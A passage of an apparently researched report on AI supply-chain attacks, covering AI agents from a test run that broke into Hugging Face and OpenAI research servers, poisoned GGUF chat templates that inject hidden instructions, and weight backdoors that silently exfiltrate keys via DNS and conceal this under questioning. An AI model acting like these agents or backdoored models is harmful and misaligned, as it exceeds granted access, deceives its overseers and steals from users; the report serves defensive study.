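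This would have been much more effective than a fake repository. Users who checked the account name would have found the right one, with a genuine history and download count. DeepSeek's derivative had 50,000 downloads a day. At that rate, an altered version left up for the three days from 11 to 13 July would have had about 150,000 downloads. Many would have been automated, but some would have gone to cloud companies and GGUF converters, who would have passed the altered model on.

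The repository's public history would have listed the new version, so the owner might have noticed an update that nobody on the team had made. An intruder who controlled the storage servers could perhaps have replaced the file without creating a new version. In that case, the change could have been detected only by comparing the file with an older copy or with a record of what it should contain. Ordinary use would probably not have revealed a backdoor.

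Hugging Face could have restored the original within minutes of finding out, but tracing the copies would have taken far longer. The company's download records might have identified some of the people who downloaded the file during those three days, but not those who got it from a converter or a cloud service, or who used a derivative.

### Checksums, pinned versions and signatures

A checksum is a short string of characters that a program computes from the whole contents of a file. If anyone changes even one weight, the checksum changes completely, and with a modern method nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same checksum. A user who recorded a model's checksum in June can compute it again in August to check whether the file is the same. But an intruder who can replace a file on a website can often replace the checksum printed next to it, so the comparison is only useful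 if the user recorded the original checksum before the file was replaced or got it through another channel.

Pinning means requesting a particular version of a repository instead of the latest, using the identifier that Hugging Face gives each version. Later changes by the owner or an intruder then don't affect the user who pinned it. Zaban and Shani recommend pinning for this reason, and their timing attacks depend on requests for the latest version. Pinned users also miss corrections, so someone who pinned a version during an attack would keep the sabotaged file until they changed the setting.

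A digital signature lets users check that a file came from its publisher. The publisher computes checksums for all the files in the package and signs the list with a secret private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder at the hub without that private key can replace the files but cannot produce a valid signature for the replacements. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a common tool for signing models in this way.

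The July break-in is a reason to keep model-signing keys off a hub's servers. On 12 July one of the agents used key material taken from Hugging Face's servers to forge a login token, which it used to download a private file. Model signatures, like login tokens, depend on secret keys. If a hub signed models for its users and kept the keys on its own servers, an intruder with enough access could sign a sabotaged model as easily as the publisher could.

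The protection that each measure gives depends on the attack:

| Attack | Checksum recorded earlier | Pinned version | Publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike repository | No help, since the user has no earlier record of it | No help | Helps only if the user checks whose signature it is |
| New version uploaded from a stolen account | Reveals the change | Keeps the old version | Reveals the change, unless the thief also has the key |
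| File replaced on the hub's servers | Reveals the change | Helps only if the user's software also checks the contents | Reveals the change, unless the intruder also has the key |
| Backdoor already in the publisher's own model | No help | No help | No help |

The attacker behind Open-OSS could have signed the fake Privacy Filter with a valid Open-OSS key, and the signature would have correctly shown that the files came from Open-OSS. To spot the fake, users would have had to know that OpenAI signs with a different key, and people who don't notice the account name are unlikely to check the key.

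The last row of the table describes the most important limit. All three measures can prove that a file is the one somebody released, but not that the model was sound at the time. If a developer's training data contained a backdoor, or an employee added one, the developer would sign the model in good faith and the signature would be valid. The developer's checksum and signature also stop applying once someone else quantises the file.

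### A break-in at a hosted provider

The same family of agents also compromised OpenAI's own research servers in July. One agent attacked the internal store from which OpenAI's test systems fetched software, and saved its own container image (a packaged program with everything it needs to run) under the name of a trusted one. Any test system that requested the trusted image could then have received the agent's version. This is the kind of silent replacement imagined above for a popular model, but it happened inside a company that makes closed models. OpenAI confirmed the substitution and found no evidence that any system had run the false image.

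On 19 July agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment, along with access tokens for the service that stores its secrets. OpenAI says that none of this affected customer data or its products. The incident shows that a leading provider of hosted models could lose control of part of its network. It does not show that an intruder could have changed the weights of a model in public use, because these were research machines.

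OpenAI was also slow to understand what was happening. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. The staff on duty traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

The main difference for customers is that they can check downloaded weights for tampering themselves, but not hosted ones. Anyone who downloaded a model before July can compare its checksum with that of the file Hugging Face offers today. OpenAI's customers have no file to compare. If an intruder had replaced a hosted model's weights, customers would have learned of it only if the provider had noticed and told them, or if the answers had become strange enough to attract attention.

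However, a hosted provider can repair the damage more quickly, as OpenAI did when it rolled back GPT-4o, although a rollback doesn't undo the harm from any bad answers already given. OpenAI had similar control over the research model that led the break-in, because it held all the copies it knew of. By 25 July it had stopped all use of that model and the models derived from it, and it later moved the saved copies into restricted storage.

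## Hidden instructions in downloaded model files, November 2026

In November 2026 a security researcher found five models on Hugging Face that worked and chatted normally, but whose files someone had altered to attack the people running them. By contrast, the agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently did not tamper with its public models, and the fake Privacy Filter did not need a working model.

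*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a 26 November scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, of which 226,310 contained GGUF files. The five malicious models had 2,428 downloads by the next day. Two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, had uploaded them under names that all advertised uncensored or abliterated models. Many people want such models and usually have to get them from strangers.

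### The Mir2k and timdedid campaigns

Mir2k, a new account, created 14 repositories on 22 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), which summarises Düzgün's findings. Twelve were empty and were named after models that people expected other developers to release, perhaps so that Mir2k could fill them later. The other two held working models, with 1,488 and 458 downloads.

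Both of Mir2k's model files had a Windows program attached after the weights. A GGUF file starts with a header and tables that list where each block of weights begins and ends. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the parts on that list, so anything after the last block has no effect on the model and causes no warning. (The safetensors format prevents this because its loader rejects files with leftover bytes.) In one file, Mir2k added about half a megabyte of filler after the program, which would defeat a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes. In the other, Mir2k compressed the program, which removed the patterns that scanners look for. ThreatRoundup says antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on either file.

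The attached program could not start on its own. Mir2k first uploaded the files with clean chat templates, then replaced both templates on 26 November. The new templates added a hidden instruction to every conversation, which made the model begin each answer with a command. If a user copied the command into PowerShell, the Windows command line, the command extracted the program from the model file and ran it. Mir2k replaced the templates again the same day so that the command would search more of the user's folders for the model file.

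The program, which Düzgün calls ollie, gives an attacker remote control of the computer. It can steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take screenshots and webcam pictures, and target two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. It mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. It also restarts itself every ten minutes and marks itself as essential to Windows, so ending the process crashes the computer.

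People who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November have the trojan on their disks, but not the instruction that would lead them to run it. They would get the new template, which contains that instruction, only if they downloaded the file again. Mir2k may have waited to add the instruction so that people would download the models while their templates still looked harmless.

The timdedid account used a simpler method, with no hidden program in the files. Its three repositories held identical copies of a small Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and had 482 downloads in total. When the user's latest message included a very common phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction. This directed any agent that could use PowerShell to download a script from a website and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

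The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün notes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of infections must be lower still. A Mir2k download caused an infection only if the file had the new template and a Windows user then ran the command. For timdedid, the user had to connect the model to an agent with permission to run commands, and the model had to follow the fake instruction. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) says that nobody knows how many computers were infected. Even the download total is small, about what DeepSeek's popular Qwen derivative gets in 70 minutes.

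### How a template changes the answers

A language model reads one continuous text and has no separate channel for instructions. The chat template builds that text by joining a list of messages, each labelled system, user or assistant, with markers that the model learned during fine-tuning. System messages normally come from whoever set up the model, and fine-tuning teaches the model to give them priority over what the user types.

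Templates are programs because they have to perform tasks such as listing the tools that an agent can use, so they can contain conditions. An attacker can add a condition that checks the user's latest message for a trigger and, if it finds one, inserts an extra system message at the top of the text. The inserted message has the same markers as a genuine one, so the model cannot tell them apart. The model follows the attacker's instruction because its developer trained it to follow instructions.

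The attacker can therefore leave the weights untouched and needs no training data, expensive hardware or access to the victim's computer. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* notes that the attacker can add fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds. Users do not see the inserted message because a chat window shows the conversation, not the text the template makes from it. Filters that check the user's message also miss it because the template adds it after the check.

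An older template attack relied on a flaw, disclosed by researchers in 2024, that let a template run code directly on the computer that loaded it. JFrog says that for GGUF files this is known to work only in versions of the llama-cpp-python library older than 0.2.72, so updating the library fixes it. An update cannot fix the attacks by Mir2k and timdedid in the same way, because templates are meant to add text to the conversation.

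### Experiments with poisoned templates

*LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) demonstrated the attack on one model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, more than a year before Düzgün's scan. Fogel and a colleague at the security company Pillar Security then worked with two researchers at Fujitsu on *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, which tested eighteen models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

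In the first test the models answered factual questions. When a prompt contained the trigger, a polite phrase asking for a precise answer, the poisoned template inserted an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 questions under each of four conditions: with the original or the poisoned template, and with or without the trigger. Average accuracy was 90% with the original template and no trigger, and 15% with the poisoned template and the trigger. The wrong answers were fluent. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, a model with the poisoned template said a doctor, although the correct answer was a priest.

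Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average when only the trigger or only the poisoned template was present. Without the trigger, the poisoned template produces exactly the same text as the original, so the model's behavior can differ only by chance. A user could therefore test such a model for months without discovering the backdoor, unless a test happened to include the trigger.

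Larger models were not safer. The 70-billion-parameter Llama answered only 0.2% of the questions correctly when triggered, presumably because it was good at following the instruction to answer wrongly. Fogel (2026) reports in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* that models that scored high on instruction-following tests also had high attack success rates.

A second test measured whether a backdoored template could make models put an attacker's web address in their answers. When triggered, the models did so 90% of the time if the address was visible, 81% if it was in a hidden comment, and 67% if the model had to encode it. No model did so unless both the backdoor and the trigger were present. Fogel and colleagues repeated their tests with three of the models on four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model. Success rates differed by less than 5% on average between engines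 because each one runs the template that comes in the file.

The tests on agents are more worrying because an agent can act on the hidden instruction. In one test, a web-browsing agent bought goods from a mock shop, and the trigger was the appearance of a payment form. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and full card details to the attacker's server, then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in the three trials that never reached the payment form. In the other test, a coding agent built a web application and, once triggered, added a link to the attacker's script without mentioning it in its summary of the work. Anyone who later opened the application would have run that script in their browser, so the harm could spread from the developer who downloaded the model to users who had never heard of it.

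These demonstrations had only a handful of trials each, but Fogel and colleagues also ran 3,868 agent episodes on two standard sets of tasks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. With the trigger, a Mistral model with 8 billion parameters did what the attacker wanted in 61% of AgentDojo episodes and 83% of Agent Security Bench episodes. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b did so in 69% and 34%, respectively. The 34% overstates the trigger's effect, because the model chose the attacker's tool 17% of the time even with a clean template. Without the trigger, no model did what the attacker wanted in more than 1% of AgentDojo episodes.

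The paper slightly overstates its result when it says that the attack bypassed every defence tested. One defence, a warning added to the prompt, cut the attack's success rate on the Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every legitimate task, so nobody would use this defence. The other defences made almost no difference because they were designed to catch instructions hidden in emails, web pages and tool descriptions.

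Qwen3-8B was the most resistant of the three models: attacks succeeded 19% of the time on AgentDojo. In most of the failed attacks, the model's long reasoning either stayed on the user's task or used up the available space before the model could act, so Fogel and colleagues do not credit its resistance to better safety. The timdedid models are much smaller members of the same family, so their hidden instruction may often have failed too. But its trigger was so common that it would have had many chances to work.

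### Three scans of public templates

The experiments show what happens when someone runs a poisoned file, but not how many such files exist, which Fogel described as an open question in February 2026. Three large scans have found very few.

| Scan | Examined | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time* | About 156,000 GGUF models, January 2026 | No malicious templates |
| *Canary* | 185,000 models with over 130,000 templates | 24 dangerous templates, 4 of which only change the model's behaviour |
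| Düzgün | All public model repositories, 26 November 2026 | 5 malicious models |

Hodgkinson works for Splunk, which makes data-search software. The scan downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, where the template is. After removing duplicates and other clutter, Hodgkinson had about 50 templates to inspect, and concluded that template poisoning was "plausible but currently unexploited". That was a reasonable conclusion from those 50, but there may have been many more templates. Fogel counted around 2,600 distinct ones on Hugging Face in the same month. The two counts may define "distinct" differently, but a program that groups similar templates could easily hide a backdoor of a few lines.

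*Canary* is an automated audit that looks for suspicious logic in templates without running them. Twenty of its 24 finds try to run code on the computer, which works only in old versions of llama-cpp-python. The other four are closer to the attacks by Mir2k and timdedid. One of the four adds a link to the conversation and instructs the model not to mention that it has hidden instructions.

The audit claims no false positives, but it also calls its findings risk indicators rather than verdicts, and the second description seems safer. The repository with the hidden link has the word "test" in its name, so it may have been a researcher's experiment. It is not among Düzgün's five models, even though that scan covered the whole site. Perhaps its owner had already removed it, or Düzgün judged it harmless or missed it. A count of malicious templates depends partly on how the person counting judges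 the uploader's intent.

A scan also shows only what was online at the time. If Düzgün had examined Mir2k's templates on 25 November, they would have looked clean. Someone who checked the end of the files would still have found the attached program, but Hodgkinson's method, which reads only the first 20 megabytes, could not have. Scans of Hugging Face also leave out other download sites, companies' private collections, and repositories that their owners have since deleted.

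Subtle instructions would be the hardest for any scan to find. Mir2k's template made every answer start with a strange command, and timdedid's contained the address of a script. A template that told a coding model to prefer a particular software library would contain nothing so obviously malicious, and a reviewer might think it was just the converter's preference. None of the scans checked the weights for backdoors.

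Still, the low counts are evidence that poisoned templates are rare. Five malicious models among 226,310 repositories is about one in 45,000, and three people or teams looking independently would probably have noticed if poisoned templates were common. The experiments suggest that editing a template takes little skill, but attackers may rarely have done it because they had easier ways to steal passwords, such as the fake Privacy Filter. A poisoned template will become more useful to an attacker as more people give local models access to their files and command lines, and the November models may be early signs of this.

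### Checking and cleaning a file

A poisoned template is much easier to find than a backdoor in the weights, because a template is readable text. Fogel recommends comparing the template with the developer's original before using the model. This works even for abliterated models, whose weights always differ from the developer's. Removing refusals does not require a new template, so a user can reasonably ask why the template has changed.

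A difference between the template on a repository's page and the one inside the file does not prove that anyone meant harm. Hodgkinson found many such differences, and nearly all were matters of style or came from adapting the model to another program. Fogel points out that models that use tools often need special templates, and that this gives an attacker a plausible excuse for an unusual one. Someone therefore has to read the changed lines to judge what they do.

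The user also has to read the right template. In 2025, when a repository offered several GGUF files, Hugging Face's page displayed only the first file's template. Fogel showed that an attacker could put a clean template in that file and a poisoned one in the version that most people download, so a user who checked the page would not see the poisoned template.

Finding a program attached to the end of a GGUF file is simpler. The tables at the start give the position and size of every block of weights, so software can work out where the file should end and report anything after it. Hugging Face's virus scan would probably not have helped with the larger Mir2k model. KIberblick notes that the scan covers only files under 2 GB, and a model with 9 billion parameters is usually larger than that even after quantisation.

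Düzgün released a free tool, gguf-radar, that checks the template and the end of the file without running the model. It can also build a new copy of the file with the original weights but without the poisoned template or the hidden program. KIberblick had not tested the tool and advises people to read its code before using it, since it appeared only on 27 November. Users can also keep the original file and set their software to use a template they have reviewed, but this leaves any hidden program in place.

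A pinned version or a recorded checksum from before 26 November would have protected users only against the new template, because the trojan was in the file from the start.

Cleaning the model file does not fix a computer that has already run the trojan. That computer needs the same treatment as one infected through the fake Privacy Filter. KIberblick also suggests keeping the file until someone has decided whether it is needed as evidence.

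### Copies after the takedown

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick. This stopped new downloads from those pages but did not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

One of the timdedid models was also still available that day on Ollama's own download site, where its page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick compared the file's checksum with the one Düzgün had published, and they matched. The copy had the same account name and Düzgün had already identified the model, so it should have been one of the easiest to find. A renamed copy would have been harder to find by searching, although its checksum would still have matched. If someone had converted the model again and kept the template, the checksum would have been different too.

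Companies have a similar problem internally. Fogel describes employees copying models from public sites into private collections. A takedown at Hugging Face doesn't remove those copies, and the security staff may not know they exist. KIberblick therefore advises people to look for the five models on servers and in internal stores as well as on their own computers, and to use the checksums to find renamed copies.

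### Responsibility for checking templates

Fogel reported the template problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later the company replied that this was a matter of how its pages display templates, not a vulnerability. It said it would not change the design immediately but would consider the issue in later versions. LM Studio replied on 20 June that users are responsible for reviewing models and downloading ones they can trust.

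The companies had a point, since custom templates are a normal feature and neither company can know what every uploader intends. But users could hardly do the reviewing LM Studio expected. Fogel found that LM Studio's model browser did not show templates and that the program loaded whichever one came with the file without asking. Neither company's answer made anyone responsible for comparing a converter's template with the developer's, either. Hugging Face was better placed to do this than any individual user because it had both files.

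### Templates in a hosted service

Hosted models also use chat templates, but the operator writes the template and runs it on its own servers, and customers send only their messages. A stranger therefore cannot do to a closed service's customers what Mir2k did.

Customers of a company that hosts open models have less protection, because the company may have downloaded the model and its template from the same public site as everyone else. Companies use vLLM and SGLang, two of the four engines Fogel and colleagues tested, to serve models to many customers, and the poisoned templates worked in both. One careless download by such a company could expose far more people than the five November models did.

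An operator that finds a bad template can replace it for every customer at once, much as OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o.

Outsiders can discover a poisoned template much more easily in a published file than in a closed service, whose template they cannot examine directly. Düzgün needed no permission from Hugging Face or the uploaders to examine every public repository on the site, and found Mir2k's new templates on the day they appeared.

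## Coding models given backdoors at low cost

A backdoor in a model's weights is much harder to find than the malicious chat templates of November 2026. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that one person with a single graphics processor can make one in an afternoon for less than $100.

### Ten poisoned examples

Katie Paxton-Fear lectures on cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the code security company Semgrep. In July 2026 she described how she had poisoned an open-weight model. Digital Trends, which drew on an article in The Register, reports that she first ran a harmless test of whether fine-tuning could make a model swap JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. It could, so she then trained in a backdoor. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine.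 The work took about an hour and cost under $100.

The strength of this result is hard to judge. Digital Trends does not name the model or give the number of requests she tested, so "reliably" could rest on a handful of answers or on thousands. The article mentions no comparison with the unaltered model, which matters because ordinary models also sometimes write insecure code. It does not report what set off the insecure code or whether the model's other abilities suffered. A French report, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, describes hidden behaviour that depends on specific conditions, as a backdoor's would. Such behaviour would be much harder to catch than exploitable code in answer to every request.

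The security company AISLE has documented a similar experiment far better. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada fine-tuned five open models with between 8 billion and 117 billion parameters, including two Qwen coding models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The altered models were supposed to repair security flaws correctly in any project. In files from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they were also supposed to add one harmless line that only printed a short message. The models had to recognise kernel code from file paths and coding style, because the trigger was not a particular word.

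Mada trained most of the models on 2,500 examples, of which 802 contained the extra line. Another 787 showed the same kinds of flaw without the extra line, in other projects written in the same language, including other operating systems. In a test of 941 prompts, all five models added the line in all 613 kernel prompts and in none of the other 328, and they still repaired the original flaw every time. The unaltered models never added the line. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model, and Mada puts the computing cost at about $30.

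These controls make the result more convincing than the press accounts of Paxton-Fear's, but it has limits. Three-quarters of the kernel prompts used files Mada had kept out of the training data, but there were only four such files. The two examples Mada prints pair a real file path with a short function that looks as if it was written for the test, so the path alone may have set off the backdoor. A line that prints a message is also easier to teach than a subtle security flaw. Mada says a model could learn to insert complex flaws, but did not test this. AISLE also sells a product for companies that want to run open models safely.

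Paxton-Fear's figure of ten examples is low, but not far below those in other work. Mada cites a 2025 study in which about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000 planted a working backdoor in a code model.

Her claim that larger models were easier to compromise has less support. Digital Trends gives no model sizes or success rates for it. It could be true, since larger models often learn a pattern from fewer examples. But when Anthropic trained models from scratch, a fixed number of poisoned documents worked about equally well in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Mada's results can't show whether size matters because all five models scored 100%. A proper test would be to train models of several sizes on the same few examples and count how often each misbehaved.

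### How training ties a trigger to a behaviour

Fine-tuning shifts a model's weights to make the outputs in the training examples more likely. A saboteur mixes examples that pair the trigger with malicious output and examples that have no trigger and normal output. Weight changes that made the model misbehave all the time would make it do badly on the normal examples, and training would correct them, so the changes that remain depend on the trigger. Some part of the model's internal activity comes to indicate that the trigger is present, and this changes the output.

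The backdoor doesn't lower ordinary test scores because it stays inactive on tasks without the trigger. The normal examples also determine how narrow the trigger is. Mada included flaws from other operating systems because without them the model might have reacted to anything that resembled kernel code.

An experiment called BadSeek used a less direct method in early 2025, when many people were questioning the safety of running DeepSeek's models. According to *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025), a developer retrained only part of the first layer of a Qwen coding model with 7 billion parameters. That layer normally passes a representation of the system prompt to the rest of the model. After the change, it passed on what it would have produced if the system prompt had also contained an instruction to insert a backdoor. The developer did not change the later layers, which followed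 the false instruction as they would a real one. The effect is much like that of a poisoned chat template, except that the extra instruction never appears as text.

The developer trained the backdoor into BadSeek with fewer than 100 example prompts and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The model then added a link to an outside script when it wrote web pages. When used to screen email, it classified every message from the developer's own domain as safe. The article describes the backdoor as reliable but gives no success rate. When asked for its instructions, BadSeek revealed the false ones, although the developer thought further training could easily prevent this. The developer put the model on Hugging Face and said openly what it was, so BadSeek was not sabotage.

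### Editing the weights directly

A saboteur can also change the weights without training. In November 2026 the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos described a method called Lazarus, which edits neurons (the small units that make up a model's layers) that are almost never active. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten was enough. An edited neuron becomes active when the trigger appears and forces the model to output a particular piece of text, and several together can produce a whole command. Because these neurons were almost never active before, the edit has little effect on the model's other answers.

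TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test in which an agent with 8 billion parameters was asked to repair a web server. It worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a common network error, which triggered the backdoor, and the agent issued a command to download and run an outside script. Papailiopoulos says that Anthropic's Claude discovered much of the technique by itself after he asked it whether a model could be backdoored without retraining. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, says that the research justifies preparation but that its "framing gets ahead of the evidence".

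Results from a wider range of models support some of that caution. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes Neural Sentinel, a project that tried to plant backdoors in 18 models from 14 architecture families, ranging from 124 million to 31 billion parameters. At each step, a program calculated which group of weights would do most to make the model answer a trigger with a chosen word, and adjusted that group.

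The best result was on Microsoft's small model Phi-2. The edit took 300 steps, or about five and a half minutes, and changed about 5,600 of the model's 2.78 billion weights (roughly 0.0002%). On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's first choice for the next piece of text matched the original's at every position Tanveer checked.

Few of the other models were as easy to backdoor. Eight of the 18, including Phi-2, produced the chosen word after edits of the standard size. Two more did so after larger edits, and one with different triggers. Tanveer reports no success with the remaining seven, although one of those runs stopped after only 108 steps. The smallest model was among the successes and the largest was among the failures, so larger models were not always easier to backdoor. A success means only that the word appeared in a single generated answer, so the results do not show how often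 a trigger would work.

Planting a backdoor without visible damage was harder still. Tanveer compared six edited models with their originals, and only Phi-2 stayed within the study's limit for changes to ordinary predictions. Another Microsoft model, Phi-4-mini, produced the chosen word, but its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts normal text) rose from 33 to nearly 11,000, so anyone using it would have noticed that something was wrong.

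Phi-2's backdoor was also fragile. After Tanveer rounded the weights to 8-bit precision, the model no longer produced the chosen word in full. A volunteer who quantised the file might therefore have disabled the backdoor by accident, although Tanveer's rounding was simpler than the methods used for GGUF files.

Tanveer then tried to make ten of the models produce a tool-use request, which is longer than a single word. Three did, not including Phi-2. No program acted on the requests, so Neural Sentinel shows only what models can be made to write and doesn't test what would happen in use. The project's scanner correctly labelled four of five backdoored models but marked the fifth and all 17 clean ones as suspicious.

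In *TrojanMaxxing*, a team from Purdue and Stony Brook universities had commercial AI agents, running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, edit a model's weights. The team gave each agent a written goal, some sample images and tools for changing weights, but prohibited it from training the model. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look up earlier attacks. They studied how the target model processed images, designed a faint visual trigger, edited the weights and sent promising versions to a separate server, which returned only overall scores.

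The five targets had between 500 million and 4 billion parameters. The trigger worked 93% to 100% of the time on the three that filter forbidden images, and 78% to 100% of the time on the two that read text in images. Performance on clean images hardly changed, and the agents cost less than $30 per model. These rates cover whole sets of test images, whereas Neural Sentinel recorded single successes. The team still ran the tests on its own machine, and no real site relied on the altered filters.

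Safeguards in the commercial agents offered little protection. The team presented the task as harmless weight editing, and the agent's safety filter stopped only one of six runs on image filters. A later change to those safeguards might stop more, but attackers could switch to an open-weight agent if one became capable enough.

### The same backdoor in an agent

A backdoor in a model that only chats can only produce text, which does no harm until someone acts on it. Insecure code, for example, has to get through whatever review the user does. In an agent, the model writes requests to use tools, and the program around it, called a harness, carries them out with whatever access the user has granted. The same backdoor can then read files or send data within seconds, before anyone has reviewed the model's output.

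In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Goldberg backdoored a Qwen model with only 600 million parameters and connected it to an existing, unmodified harness. An ordinary office request triggered the model to instruct the harness to collect passwords and a record of the session and send them to an outside address. Goldberg gives no success rates and calls the method simple, but the example shows that a model does not need to be very capable to do damage when other software carries out its instructions.

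JFrog's October 2026 study, *Model-as-a-Trojan*, tested a similar attack much more thoroughly. JFrog fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for about three hours on one Apple computer. The backdoor needs no trigger phrase. At the start of a conversation, if the model can use a command line, it issues a command that reads a secret key from its environment and sends the key out. It then answers the user normally without mentioning the command. In a chat with no command line, the model does nothing unusual, so a test there would find no problem.

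Many companies run agents in containers, closed environments with little or no internet access. Most containers can still make DNS lookups, which turn the names of websites into network addresses, because much software fails without them. JFrog's model hid the stolen key in the names it looked up. The lookups eventually reached a server that stood in for the attacker's, and JFrog counted a theft only if it could rebuild the key from that server's log.

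The theft worked even when the container blocked all other traffic. It also worked in all 20 trials with a system prompt forbidding it. The model never disclosed the behaviour in ten trials of direct questioning. Allowing lookups only for approved names stopped the theft.

In this study, unlike in Neural Sentinel, commands actually ran and data left a container. But JFrog owned the containers and the secrets, and a real company might have required approval for each command or kept its keys elsewhere. *Model-as-a-Trojan* also describes two related experiments. In SilentCall, the model added requests to steal login details only once the computer's date reached a chosen year, and they then appeared in at least 99.6% of its triggered answers. In the other, the security company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 training a Qwen model that caused the coding agent Codex to download and run a script,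 which sent a project's secrets to an outside server.

Microsoft security researchers similarly warn that poisoned datasets and models can let an attacker run code through a coding agent (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026, *Trained to betray*).

A hosted model is not necessarily safer in this respect. Many coding agents run commands on the developer's own computer even when the model is on a provider's servers. A hosted model with a backdoor could send the same requests to all of those computers.

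### The lack of confirmed cases

Nobody has publicly confirmed a malicious backdoor in the weights of a model that unsuspecting users downloaded. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) found no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. In November, Help Net Security reported that Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus. The suspicions about DeepSeek-R1 and Grok, examined in a later section, concern their developers and remain unproven.

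Mada writes that attacks of this kind have already happened in the wild, but the example is PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration rather than an attempt by a criminal or government to harm users. A model altered to give false information was uploaded to a public hub, where it looked just like the real one. This showed that a hub could distribute such a model without anyone being warned.

The lack of cases may mean that these attacks are rare. A backdoor in the weights is useful to an attacker only if the right people adopt the model and the trigger then appears, and the attacker may never learn whether either happened. Attackers have also barely used poisoned chat templates, which are easier to make, so they have probably not used backdoored weights much either.

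The other explanation is that the attacks go unnoticed. Banerjee, who writes on AI policy, points out that nobody hears about the most successful sabotage operations, because victims are reluctant to admit a compromise and attackers have no reason to publicize it. Neither the template scans nor the hubs' malware scanners could have found a backdoor in the weights. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden for years would also have good reason to put the backdoor there rather than in a template, so the low number of bad templates is weaker evidence about such attackers.

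Which explanation is better probably depends on the type of backdoor. One that stole keys from every agent, like JFrog's, would leave traces in the network logs of many organisations. If such a model had become popular, somebody would probably have found it by now, so the lack of reports is fair evidence that these attacks are rare. A backdoor that added subtle flaws only for certain organisations, as in Rescorla's example, would leave very little evidence, so the lack of reports shows almost nothing about how common such attacks are. Even if backdoor attacks have been rare so far, they may not stay rare, because commercial agents able to edit another model's weights are so new.

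### Access to the weights

Anyone can alter an open model and republish it, but getting people to use the altered version is harder. A saboteur could inflate the download count, as the person behind the fake Privacy Filter apparently did, or offer a version that is better at some popular task.

The low costs in these experiments matter much less for hosted models, because only insiders, intruders and people who can influence the training data can change those models' weights. A $100 training bill will not deter an intruder who has reached a leading provider's weights. Direct editing could still help that intruder, because it avoids a long training run that staff might notice. Microsoft says a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could give someone the access Lazarus needs, so models a company builds for itself are also exposed.

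A provider that keeps a trusted original can compare it with the version in use. Papailiopoulos says reliable detection requires this comparison, and Microsoft recommends making it before deployment and after every update. Users of an open model can do the same if the developer has published a clean original.

People disagree about how much can be done when there is no trusted original. Semgrep argues that models are harder to trust than ordinary programs because experts can take a program apart and work out everything it does, but nobody can do this with weights. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that this is the wrong comparison, and that users need proof of where the weights came from, training that others can reproduce, and a way to detect tampering. These measures would help if a stranger edited a published model but, like signatures, would not help if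 the developer had unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

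## Poisoned web pages in training data

Poisoned web pages can reach closed models as well as open ones, since developers of both train on the same public web.

Researchers knew by 2023 that poisoning web data could be cheap. Large image datasets often consist of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and whoever buys one of these domains controls what later downloaders receive. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated that about $60 worth of expired domains would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M (roughly 40,000 images) or COYO-700M (cited in Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, *Anti-AI in the Wild*, 2026). Carlini's team also pointed out that developers use copies of Wikipedia made on a predictable schedule. A false edit made just before a page is copied would stay in the copy even if volunteers corrected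 the live page minutes later.

This work did not establish how much poisoned text an attacker needs to sabotage a language model. Researchers mostly assumed that the attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model.

### The 250-document experiment

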